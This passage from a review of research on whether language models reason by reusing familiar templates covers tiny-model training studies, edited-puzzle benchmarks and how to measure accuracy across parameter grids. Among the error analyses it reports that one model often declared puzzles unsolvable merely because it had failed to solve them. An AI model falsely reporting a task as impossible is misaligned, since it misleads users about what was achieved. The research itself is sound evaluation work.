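Changing the length of problems caused equally abrupt failures. A model trained on four-letter words solved all problems with four letters and none with two, three, five or six. One model trained only on problems that apply R twice was asked to apply R once to AABD. The correct answer was NNOQ, but the model wrote an eight-letter string ending in NNOQ, which made the chain look like one with two steps, and then answered AABD. This is the right answer to the two-step problem, because applying R twice restores the original word.

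The format tests are harder to interpret because some of them changed more than the question's wording. The team inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question, and accuracy fell as they made more changes. But deleting one of two operations changes the task, and replacing a letter with a meaningless symbol can leave a question without a clear answer.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem that the expected test error is at most the training error plus 2BΔ and a term for sampling noise. B is the largest possible loss on a problem, and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the training and test distributions differ. If the two have no problems in common, as with four-letter and five-letter words, Δ is 1 and the bound is roughly 2B. Any model meets that bound because no error can exceed B, so the theorem is consistent with the failures but doesn't predict them.

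### Do tiny models tell us about large ones?

Models this small may have little in common with the systems people use. The smallest had 62,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The first version of the study also used an everyday example, in which a Gemini model reasoned that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that it was a normal year. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, got this question right.

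In the current version, Zhao and colleagues address the objection by testing larger models. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found the same pattern. They also trained two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, further on the letter puzzles. Both then solved every problem of the kind they had trained on. On new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B got 8.5% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, neither solved any one-step problems, and on three-step problems LLaMA3-8B got 0% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.26%.

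This shows that size alone doesn't prevent templates. It doesn't show that broad training produces them, because in the final stage both models were trained on millions of examples from one very narrow family. A model trained on only two-step problems in that stage may have acquired the habit then. The models trained from scratch also soon learned to solve the new task when it made up as little as 0.015% of the further training data. Zhao and colleagues call such training a patch that only widens the familiar region a little, but the fast learning could equally mean that the models already had most of what they needed. Testing deployed models on altered problems gives more direct evidence about them.

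Other small models have done better. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained models on short chains and found that they could solve longer combinations they had never seen, while models trained without intermediate steps could not. They argue mathematically that the error on the whole task is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its steps, and that the constant doesn't grow with the number of steps. For example, if a model makes each of 20 steps correctly 99.5% of the time, the chance of any mistake is at most 10%. The argument requires that the steps in the new task resemble those in training, and that the model's text always contains what it needs for the next step. The results of *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* fall in between. Writing out steps helped most on problems between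 the settings used in training, but the models still failed on many problems beyond those settings, especially when the structure of the brackets changed.

### When each step depends only on the latest state

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) gives the most detailed account of when training yields reusable steps. If the next token in a chain of thought depends only on the last few tokens, every chain of thought is a path through a de Bruijn graph. Each point in this graph is a short stretch of text, and each arrow adds one token, leading to the next stretch. A model that has learned all the arrows can follow any path, including ones that never occurred in training.

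There are far fewer arrows than paths. Take a simplified case in which every chain has ten stages, each stage can be in one of three states, and any state can follow any other. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different chains. But between two neighbouring stages there are only nine possible steps, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 steps in all. Nine well-chosen chains contain every one of them. Random chains are less efficient, because they repeat steps. Nadgir and colleagues prove that the expected number of random chains needed to cover a share 1 − ε of all chains is at most

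|E| / ε

where |E| is the number of arrows. To cover 95% of the chains in the simplified case, one would need at most 81 / 0.05 = 1,620 on average, or under 3% of the total.

They also prove that short chains are enough to cover every arrow in graphs of a certain kind, so a model could learn from short problems and solve much longer ones. In tests on artificial data, small models learned over 95% of the possible chains from as few as one in 10¹¹ of them. But the models needed many more examples when the team disguised the short-range pattern in the text by giving the tokens different meanings at different positions.

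To try this on a more familiar task, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 50,000 equations with worked solutions. Take −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One kind of solution lists only the operations: subtract 10, divide by −4, subtract 13, divide by 2, answer 10. Another also writes the current equation after each operation:

- Subtract 10: −4(2x + 13) = −132
- Divide by −4: 2x + 13 = 33
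- Subtract 13: 2x = 20
- Divide by 2: x = 10

The state is the current equation. Once it is written down, the solver needs nothing that came before it. Nadgir and colleagues trained separate models to write the state after every operation, every second operation, and so on up to every seventh. They trained one more model to never write the state and another to give only the answer.

| | State after every operation | State never written | Answer only |
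|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new equations | 97.3% | 58.7% | 56.4% |
| Right answers reached by wrong steps | 0% | 16.6% | – |

A chain of thought without states was hardly better than no chain at all. Writing the state makes solutions longer, but the extra length didn't cause the gain. The results were nearly identical when every model trained on the same amount of text, even though the model that wrote every state then trained on only half as many equations.

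The researchers then replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as "divide both sides by 5", with a fixed probability at each step. The random operation doesn't change the solution, because it treats both sides alike, but the model has to undo it or work around it. With a 20% chance of replacement per step, the model that wrote every state solved 333 of the 1,000 test equations and the one that wrote none solved 473, although the first had been more accurate without these replacements.

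The published figures allow rough estimates of how interference affected each model's accuracy. About a quarter of the equations would have had no interference. The model that wrote every state solved nearly all of those but only about 12% of the rest, while the model that never wrote the state solved about 41% of the rest. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the model that never wrote the state relied on patterns in the whole text and so depended little on any one step. The model that wrote every state tended to carry forward any mistake it made in a state, and it even continued correctly from an equation that the team had pasted in from a different problem.

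A model may recover from a damaged chain of thought because it notices the damage or because its answer never depended much on the chain, so recovery is not always a good sign. The team recommends writing the state moderately often, as a compromise between accuracy and robustness.

The model with frequent states seems to have learned steps that it could combine very freely, but only among states like those it had seen. It had not learned a general procedure for solving equations. Its accuracy held up well on problems of up to 12 operations, the longest in its training data, but fell significantly on longer ones. Unfamiliar equations with unwieldy fractions, such as 64/5 = −12x/5 − 44/5, probably caused some of the failures. Random division produces such equations, and the training problems had been designed to avoid them.

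This also suggests why the DataAlchemy models failed even though their chains included the state. They saw at most three sequences of operations, so they could succeed by recognising the whole sequence. If there were billions of possible chains, recognising each one would be impractical, and a model would have to learn the individual steps instead. If this is right, the variety of the training data matters as much as how the chain is written, though neither experiment tested that directly.

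A second task makes it less likely that the result is specific to algebra. The same small model answered questions about stories in which people move objects around, sometimes while others are out of the room. Accuracy was 86.6% when the chain tracked where everything was and what the relevant people believed, and 69.4% when it included only the key sentences. Accuracy was only 43.8% when the chain retold the whole story and noted each change without keeping a running state, although this chain was about three-quarters as long as the one that tracked states.

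Some evidence suggests that larger reasoning models also work from recent text. Nadgir and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B only the problem and the latest part of their own chain. With a window about a tenth as long as the average chain, both models kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on school problems and 80% on MATH-500. When Qwen3-14B had a random selection of earlier tokens instead, its accuracy on both tests fell almost to zero. The models still had the original problem, so they may sometimes have started again rather than continued from the recent text.

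### People also reason by pattern

People use templates too, so if a template were simply a failure to reason, people would fail to reason much of the time. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios, each with two possible completions. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. The correct answer is colder, because the coffee isn't on the stove, and 79% of people chose it. When the scenario used stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% answered that it gets colder.

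"Turning on the stove heats the food" is a template by the definition above. It works for food on the stove, but people also applied it to food on the table. Studdiford and Lupyan asked a second group to retry the questions they had got wrong and justify their answers. People tended to make the same mistake again, and some defended it, so the errors weren't just carelessness.

Many of the same scenarios were difficult for the models. To find out why, the researchers examined the internal components of Gemma-4-12B, the model whose answers best matched people's. Some components responded mainly to the objects in a scenario, such as a painting or a mountain, and others responded mainly to the relation, such as north or south. Switching off the object components reduced the match with human answers far more than switching off the relation components. Although the model represented the abstract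 relations, its resemblance to people came mainly from the components that responded to objects.

Some of the human "errors" are debatable. A reader could reasonably assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, and neither option fits that story perfectly. The instructions also told the models to reply with only the missing word, so for most of them this tested quick answers rather than chains of thought. The strongest models were less like people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, against a human average of 71%, and they avoided many of the common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't examine how these models reached their answers.

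The comparison still makes it hard to infer from a template that a general procedure is missing. Studdiford and Lupyan cite an earlier finding that people who can state the rule for even numbers often mistake 798 for an odd one, and that many who get it right still call it "less even" than 400. These people know a general procedure but sometimes answer by resemblance. A language model could do the same, so a template found in its answers describes only the routine it used on those problems, under those instructions. Testing whether it also has the general procedure would require asking it to state the rule, giving it room to write out the steps, and checking whether the errors disappear.

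## Changing a problem so that the familiar solution no longer fits

The small models in the previous section were trained narrowly and learned templates, which are routines that work on only some of the problems where a model uses them. Deployed models have much broader training, so they may not have this fault. One can test this by taking a problem whose solution they know, editing it slightly so that the solution becomes wrong, and seeing whether they still give that solution. Many models from 2024 and 2025 often did. Some from 2026 still do, at least when they answer without a long chain of thought.

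### A famous puzzle and its easy twin

Malek, Ge and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 97 well-known puzzles for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) and edited each one to make its answer obvious. They call the edited versions unpuzzles. Here is one beside its original.

| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A hundred closed lockers stand in a row. The first of 100 people opens them all. The second closes every second locker. The third changes every third locker, opening it if it is closed and closing it if it is open. The others carry on in this way, up to the hundredth person, who changes only locker 100. How many lockers are open at the end? | A hundred closed lockers stand in a row. One person opens them all. Another closes every second locker. How many lockers are open at the end? |
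| Answer | 10 | 50 |

In the original, a locker changes once for each divisor of its number. Locker 12, for example, changes six times, for 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. A locker ends up open if it changes an odd number of times. Divisors come in pairs (1 × 12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4) unless the number is a square, so only the ten square-numbered lockers end up open.

The first step of this solution no longer works in the edited puzzle. The number 3 has two divisors, 1 and 3, so locker 3 ends up closed in the original puzzle. In the edited version, the third person never comes, so the locker stays open. A Gemini model answered 10 to both versions.

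The other tests in this section follow the same design, or try to. The original problem has to be familiar, because a model that can't solve it has no old solution to misapply. The edit has to be small, so that the new problem still looks like the old one, and it should not make the problem harder. The researchers then look for wrong answers that would have been right for the original, because these show that the model reused the old solution.

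The table gives the percentage of puzzles that some of the ten models solved. The last four are reasoning models.

| Model | Originals | Unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |

These gaps exaggerate how often a user would run into the problem, because the people writing the unpuzzles had instructions to check that large models still gave the original solution, and to try another edit if the models didn't. The collection does show that such failures exist and that people can find them without much trouble.

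### Traces of the original in the answers

To see how many mistakes came from the original puzzles, four annotators read the solutions of eight models and marked anything that belonged to the original, such as an assumption that the edit had removed. They found such material in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. In 22 of these, o1 gave more or less the whole original solution and got the answer wrong. In another 10 it went wrong in some other way, and in 6 it still reached the right answer. Traces of the original therefore appeared in 32 of o1's 39 wrong solutions to the unpuzzles, or about four in five. The proportion was similar for Gemini 2.5 Pro (30 of 36) and GPT-4o (63 of 78).

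One of the six problems o1 answered correctly is about chameleons. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? The usual solution tracks S, the remainder when P + 2Y is divided by 3, where P and Y are the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons. No meeting changes S. It is 1 at the start but would be 0 if all 45 chameleons had the same colour, so the answer is no.

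The edited version has 15 purple chameleons. The answer is now plainly yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, leaving them all maroon. But o1 calculated S again, found that it was 0 at the start and would be 0 if all 47 were maroon, and concluded that they could all turn maroon. That doesn't follow, because the calculation rules out their all becoming purple or all becoming yellow but doesn't show that any series of meetings makes them all maroon. Gemini 1.5 Pro began in a similar way and got the answer wrong.

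Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles to keep the logic but remove the resemblance to the original puzzles. One rewrite replaces the chameleons with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. If a model solves the football version but not the chameleon version, the resemblance is causing the failure, not the logic. All nine models tested did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, o1's from 50% to 59%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 55% to 66%, and o3's from 75% to 80%.

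This control is weaker than it looks. The team selected unpuzzles that large models failed, and accepted a rewritten version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. This selection would produce some of the difference even if resemblance had no effect. The sample is also small, so o1's gain of 9 points amounts to six problems.

### Edits that also change the difficulty

It is hard to change a mathematics problem so that its usual method fails without also making the problem harder. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains two edited versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. After a simple edit, usually a change of numbers, the original method still works. A hard edit also changes little of the text, but the original method no longer works. Twelve doctoral students wrote the edits and made sure each one changed the answer. The table gives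 the accuracy, in percent, of five of the 18 models tested.

| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The hard edits were designed to require deeper mathematics, so these losses reflect both the added difficulty and any effect of familiarity. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to methods or assumptions carried over from the original problem. If 40% is right, carried-over methods account for o1-mini's failures on about 8 of every 100 hard problems, or roughly half of its loss. But with only 20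 errors, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%.

In one problem, for example, ten people sit at a round table, three of them are chosen at random to give presentations, and the task is to find the chance that the three sit side by side. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the presenters speak in order, and the task is to find the chance that the second sits next to both the first and the third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly observed that all three must then sit side by side, but it answered 1/12. The second presenter must also sit in the middle, which happens in a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/36.

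Here the wrong answer is the same as the answer to the original problem. Such matches were unusual, making up less than 10% of the errors on hard edits for 15 of the 18 models. But a model that reuses the original method can get a new wrong answer when the numbers change, so counting only matches would miss many cases of reuse.

Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *HardcoreLogic*, tried to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity statistically. They generated 5,250 variants of ten puzzle games, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and the Tower of Hanoi. Some variants are larger or have more entangled constraints. Others have an unusual layout or a new rule, such as a Sudoku whose diagonals cannot repeat a digit, and some have no solution. All 21 models they tested did worse on the variants than on 1,389 ordinary puzzles.

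Most of the loss came from added complexity. For the open-weight models, the team estimated that a larger search space lowered accuracy by 39 points in Sudoku and by 74 in Binario, a game of filling a grid with zeros and ones. In Sudoku, a new rule lowered accuracy by an estimated 14 points, and an unusual form, such as irregular regions or letters instead of digits, lowered it by an estimated 23.

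The new rules usually also made the puzzles harder, measured by how many guesses a standard solver program had to make. The exception is a version of Minesweeper in which the number in a cell is how many clusters of touching mines are in the neighbouring cells, instead of how many mines. Three neighbouring mines therefore count as 2 if only two of them touch. These puzzles come with more clues, so the solver guesses less often than in ordinary Minesweeper, but the models' accuracy still fell by about 30 points.

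According to Liang and colleagues, keeping track of clusters is beyond the models' "simple pattern-matching capabilities". A more mundane explanation is that the number of guesses measures only part of the difficulty. A player has to work out which mines touch before using a clue, which adds work at every step, for people as well. To show that the models were applying the ordinary rule, researchers would have to count how many of the wrong boards would have been right under that rule.

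The errors are only partial evidence that the models relied on familiar methods. The team had three AI models classify 50 errors from each of four models. False statements in the middle of the reasoning were the most common type overall. Misunderstood rules and unsuitable methods were less common, but made up a larger share of the errors on the variants than on the ordinary puzzles. On puzzles without a solution, some models presented partial solutions that were clearly wrong. MiniMax-M1, one of the weaker models, often called a puzzle unsolvable only because it had failed to solve it, while GPT-OSS-120B usually gave a valid reason.

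### The same length with a different structure

Another way to deal with difficulty is to use problems that need no guessing. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses 2-SAT, in which each problem is a list of conditions with at most two parts, such as "x is false or y is true". The solver must decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies them all. The example condition means that if x is true, y must be true, so the solver can follow chains of implications. The conditions contradict each other exactly when, for some variable x, one chain leads from "x is true" to "x is false" and another leads back. A program can check this quickly even for long lists, whereas 3-SAT, with three parts per condition, can require a long search.

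Four conditions are enough for a constructed example:

- x is false or y is true
- y is false or x is false
- x is true or z is true
- z is false or x is true

Consider four conditions: if x is true, then y is true; if y is true, then x is false; if x is false, then z is true; and if z is true, then x is true. No values satisfy all four, because if x is true it must also be false, and if x is false it must also be true. If the last condition ends with "x is false" instead, setting x to false and z to true satisfies all four, so changing one word reverses the answer without making the list longer.

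Es-Sebbani and colleagues generated lists with different structures but the same number of conditions, instead of editing single problems like this. They tested ten reasoning models with 14 to 120 billion parameters and give their main results for seven open-weight models. The table shows results for the two strongest models on lists of 50 conditions. For the contradictory lists, the figures are the percentage of correct verdicts, and for the others, the percentage of answers whose values satisfied every condition.

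| Structure | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory chains | 81.7 | 56.7 |
| Some variables with only one possible value | 76.7 | 98.3 |
| Two separate groups joined by one condition | 61.7 | 83.3 |
| Variables that must equal, or be the opposite of, another | 8.3 | 8.3 |

In the last row, at least 98% of each model's answers correctly stated that a solution existed, but the solutions given were nearly always wrong. Checking only the verdict would not have revealed these errors. Llama-3.3-70B also labeled 88% of the contradictory lists satisfiable, so its high scores on satisfiable lists are little evidence that it can tell the two kinds apart.

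The joined groups show how a shortcut can fail. Each condition in the first group requires at least one of two variables to be true, so setting every variable to true satisfies that group, while the second group requires at least one to be false and can be satisfied by setting every variable to false. This leaves only the joining condition, which requires a particular variable in the first group to be false or one in the second to be true. Accuracy was lowest when the groups were about equal in size and higher when one was much larger. The researchers suspect that models give most variables the same value, which works better when the groups are unequal. When the researchers varied the number of different variables in the conditions, accuracy also dipped at medium settings, and the two models in the table recovered at the highest settings.

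These comparisons keep the number of conditions fixed, but not other surface features, such as how often each variable recurs. The cleanest comparison changes only the relative lengths of the two contradictory chains. At 75 conditions, problems with one short chain were easier than problems with two chains of about equal length, but this did not hold consistently at other sizes. Structure clearly affects accuracy, but that alone isn't evidence for templates, because following a longer chain is more work for any solver.

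### Typing errors and deliberate edits

Users make mistakes, and a helpful model should sometimes answer the question they meant to ask. If someone writes 15 purple chameleons in a well-known puzzle that originally has 13, a typo is a reasonable guess. A model that gives the original solution may therefore have treated the change as a typo rather than overlooked it.

This objection is especially strong for a test on programming exercises. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) changed single words in 50 exercises, such as "max" to "min", and ran the models' code on the tests for the original exercises. They counted a model as reacting to the edit if its code failed those tests. They report that only 54% of generations reacted to the changed meaning. This figure comes from about 1,287 generations by three models, none of them running as a reasoning model. The 11,853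 generations mentioned in their summary also include those for two other kinds of edit, deleting text and inserting jargon.

In those 1,287 cases, the function the model had to write kept its original name. If the name contains "max" and the description asks for a minimum, the user has made a mistake in one of them, and the model can't tell which. When the name was neutral, about 66% of the generations reacted.

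Neither figure measures how often a model solved the new task. Faulty code also fails the old tests, and the models already failed 8% to 15% of the unedited exercises. Code for the new task could pass the old tests by chance. The edits accumulated over up to ten steps, so many prompts contained several changed words, and some changes may have cancelled earlier ones. Ismailov and Asanova conclude that reasoning models are less sensitive to changed meanings than ordinary models, but for these edits the difference was only 1.6 points and not statistically significant.

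Other mistakes are harder to explain as attempts to correct the user. A question about a woman called Linda asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely because it includes the second. The unpuzzle adds that Linda is active in the movement, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. This change is very unlikely to be a typing error, but o1 still answered that she was more likely to be a bank teller, and explained why a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts. It referred to the "classic form" of the question without mentioning that the options had changed.

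Huang and colleagues also showed the models the original problem and its solution before asking the edited one. A typing error is implausible here, because the user has just written out the original correctly. With the example, the large closed models solved many problems they had failed before but failed others they had solved. There were 18% to 40% as many new failures as earlier errors. The example probably didn't cause all the new failures, since some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway. For most models, accuracy on the hard edits rose by less than five points overall.

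A model can use the familiar solution even when the problem explicitly states a new rule. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewrote mathematics problems to include a rule that contradicts ordinary mathematics. One problem required adding and subtracting before multiplying and dividing, which would make 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14. The model ignored the rule and used the normal order.

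A model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 95% of them solvable. However, both models are small, and an unfamiliar rule is harder to apply even when a solver pays attention to it.

The version with football fans can't settle whether the models were correcting typing errors, because removing the resemblance to a famous puzzle removes both the reason to suspect an error and the cue for the familiar solution. A better test would keep the resemblance and state in the prompt that the wording is deliberate. If the models then stopped giving the familiar solution, they had probably been correcting the user. Even if they were, silently answering a different question misleads users who meant what they wrote.

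### From carried-over steps to templates

When a model solves a problem and then gives the same solution to an edited version that is no harder, it seems to have applied a template without checking that it fits. This argument has two gaps.

The model may have answered 10 to the edited locker puzzle because it remembered that answer or because it applied the old method. A version with 144 lockers would distinguish the two, because the old method would give 12, a remembered answer would be 10, and the right answer is 72. The chameleon solution is better evidence of a method, because o1 worked out S from the new numbers. Huang and colleagues likewise found almost no responses that repeated the original solution word for word. The responses usually reused an assumption or an approach from it.

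A model may also have the right method but use it only some of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the edited round-table problem in 10 of 20 attempts, and only three of its ten failures came from treating it as the original. In another edited problem, o1-mini had to find the smallest solution of an equation. It did so in 15 of 20 attempts, but in the other five it gave every solution, as the original problem had required.

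### Riddles without a trick, and the models of 2026

Nearly all the models discussed so far are out of date. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and edited versions without the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered each question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

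| | Riddles | Edited versions |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the edited versions much easier, so the edits hadn't made the questions harder in any ordinary sense. Several of the other tests lack this check on difficulty. Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on the edited versions.

The researchers also tested how well each model had memorized the riddles by giving it the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version.

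Some of the edited questions are a little strange. "How is this possible?" suggests that something needs explaining, and one question asks what has keys and can open locks. But people saw the same wording, and Fascendini and colleagues accepted unexpected answers if they were logically valid. They also consider the objection that looking for a trick is rational, since nearly every question that looks like a riddle has one. They reply that the models still fail to examine the question. This seems right, because the question contains all the information needed. Someone who arrives on Sunday and stays one night leaves on Monday, even if "Sunday" is the name of a horse in similar riddles.

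The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two largest drops. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest and answered 91% of all questions correctly, so it must have solved at least about 82% of the edited versions. All nine models answered with their reasoning modes off, and the prompt asked for only a one-sentence explanation. The experiment therefore shows that some 2026 models still make the mistake when they answer quickly, but not whether they would make it with a long chain of thought.

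There is less evidence about newer models with reasoning switched on. On the unpuzzles, o3 lost 13 points, compared with 27 for o1, which came out only about four months earlier. On the 64 unpuzzles with simple answers, o3 did slightly better than on the originals (75% against 73%). Newer models are not always more robust, though. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models on medical cases in which subtle evidence counts against the familiar diagnosis. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a "bias trap rate" (a measure of how often a model sticks to the familiar diagnosis) of 60.9%.

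GPT-5 also did worse on the *HardcoreLogic* variants than on ordinary puzzles, but most of those variants are harder. The cleanest of these tests uses an easier version of a familiar problem, and nobody has yet run it on the leading reasoning models of late 2026 with reasoning switched on. It is therefore unclear whether those models still use the familiar solution when it no longer fits.

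## The checkerboard pattern: definition and measurement

An edited puzzle tests a model at two points, the familiar version and the altered one. If the model fails the altered version, its routine probably stops working somewhere between them, but two points aren't enough to determine how often that happens or what it depends on. That requires measuring accuracy in every cell of a grid of parameter settings. A routine that works only for some combinations of parameters may produce patches of success and failure that have little to do with puzzle size. In the constructed Tower of Hanoi example, success and failure alternated from cell to cell.

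"Checkerboard" describes such a grid but is not an established term in AI research. Other fields have used the word for longer. Ecologists apply it to species that tend not to live on the same islands, and geographers apply it to maps where high values sit next to low ones. According to the textbook chapter *Moran's I*, a negative value of the statistic of that name means "a checkerboard pattern on the map". The statistic can also be used on a grid of accuracies.

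### Four conditions

Accuracy on a grid has a checkerboard pattern if it alternates between high and low across much of the grid and meets four conditions:

1. Neighbouring cells differ by more than sampling noise, which is the variation that comes from testing a limited number of problems and attempts.
2. The differences remain after subtracting the difficulty trend, the general fall in accuracy as problems get harder.
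3. The same cells come out high and low on freshly generated problems.
4. The highs and lows follow the parameter values, and don't come from a few odd problems that happen to be in certain cells.

An accuracy cliff is not a checkerboard because accuracy drops once and doesn't recover, so a difficulty trend explains it. Shojaee and colleagues found such cliffs in their puzzles. They also found that models sometimes made their first wrong move earlier in a larger puzzle than in a smaller one. This behaviour is uneven, but a checkerboard requires accuracy itself to fall and recover several times.

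A single dip in accuracy isn't a checkerboard pattern either. If a model solves puzzles with 3, 4, 6 and 7 disks but not with 5, the fault may be in the model or in the answer key. One low score can't show that accuracy depends on a regular property of the number of disks, such as whether it is odd or even.

The definition does not specify what causes the pattern. A checkerboard could come from a template or from a family of problems in which every second size really is harder.

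### Choosing the grid

The first step is to choose the parameters, their values and what counts as a neighbour. Long's *Spatial Autocorrelation Statistics* gives three definitions named after chess pieces: rook neighbours share an edge, bishop neighbours share a corner, and queen neighbours share either. On a checkerboard, rook neighbours have opposite values and bishop neighbours have equal ones, so the queen's definition mixes the two and nearly hides the pattern. The rook's definition is the right one here. It is also easy to interpret, because moving to a rook neighbour changes one parameter by one step.

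The steps between tested sizes have to be small enough to show the alternation. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) tested whether models could say which quadrant of a grid contained an X. The grids ranged from 2 × 2 to 300 × 300 in increments of ten, so every size was even. Even sizes suit this task because an odd grid has a middle row that belongs to no quadrant. But a study of list lengths, for example, would not show a difference between odd and even if it tested only even lengths.

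Difficulty bins can hide the pattern even when every size is tested. For example, suppose a hypothetical model solves 90% of even-sized problems and 30% of odd-sized problems. The table shows its accuracy on sizes 1 to 12, with the same number of problems at each size.

| Bin width | Accuracy in successive bins (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 90, 30, 90, 30, 90, 30, 90, 30, 90, 30, 90 |
| 2 | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 |
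| 3 | 50, 70, 50, 70 |
| 4 | 60, 60, 60 |

With bins of width two, the alternation disappears. With bins of width three, accuracy swings between 50% and 70%, because each bin contains either two odd sizes and one even size or the reverse. The swing then appears to be 20 points instead of 60, and to repeat every six sizes instead of every two. In general, an odd width w leaves a swing of 60/w points, and an even width leaves none.

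The spread of results inside a bin does not reveal a checkerboard. If a model's accuracy differs between even and odd sizes but averages 60% across the two, and a program draws each size at random with even and odd equally likely, then each answer has a 60% chance of being right. The number of right answers therefore varies exactly as it would for a model with 60% accuracy at every size. Distinguishing the two models requires a record of each problem's size, so published results that give only bin averages are not evidence against a checkerboard.

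Studies often group problems into coarse difficulty bins. *SPHINX* (2025), a set of generated visual puzzles, scores the complexity of 17 tasks from 0 to 1, then sorts the problems into "Easy" (below 0.75) and "Hard" (0.75 or above). Every model was less accurate on the hard problems. A curve with two points can only rise, fall or stay level, so this result doesn't show how accuracy changes between neighbouring settings.

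### New problems or repeated attempts

The next step is to generate problems for each cell and decide how often the model should attempt each one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model can give different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because the test contains one particular set of questions, and another set from the same source might have been easier or harder. The variances add up:

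total variance = data variance + prediction variance

If a cell contains N problems and the model attempts each one K times, the standard error of the cell's accuracy follows from this:

SE² = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / N

Repeated attempts reduce only the second term, while new problems reduce both. Suppose a cell's true accuracy is 60%, giving a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, split equally between the two terms. Testing 200 problems once each gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, while testing 20 problems ten times each gives 8.1 points, even though both produce 200 answers.

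Repeated attempts suit a fixed exam, where new questions are hard to get and both models answer the same ones. In Wang's comparisons between pairs of models on MATH-500, data noise was less than half as large as prediction noise. That result doesn't necessarily favour repeated attempts here, because a generator can easily supply new problems and two neighbouring cells can't contain exactly the same ones.

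Some cells contain only one problem. Moving five disks from peg A to peg C, for example, is always the same puzzle, so the only ways to test it more than once are to repeat the attempt, rename the pegs or reword the rules.

### How much accuracy varies by chance

Scores on small tests vary a great deal between runs of the same model. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The variation was greatest on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, so one more right answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

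The upper end of that range, 15 points, is probably not a standard deviation, because if a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. It could plausibly be the difference between the best and worst runs. Even so, many published improvements would be too small to distinguish from variation of this size.

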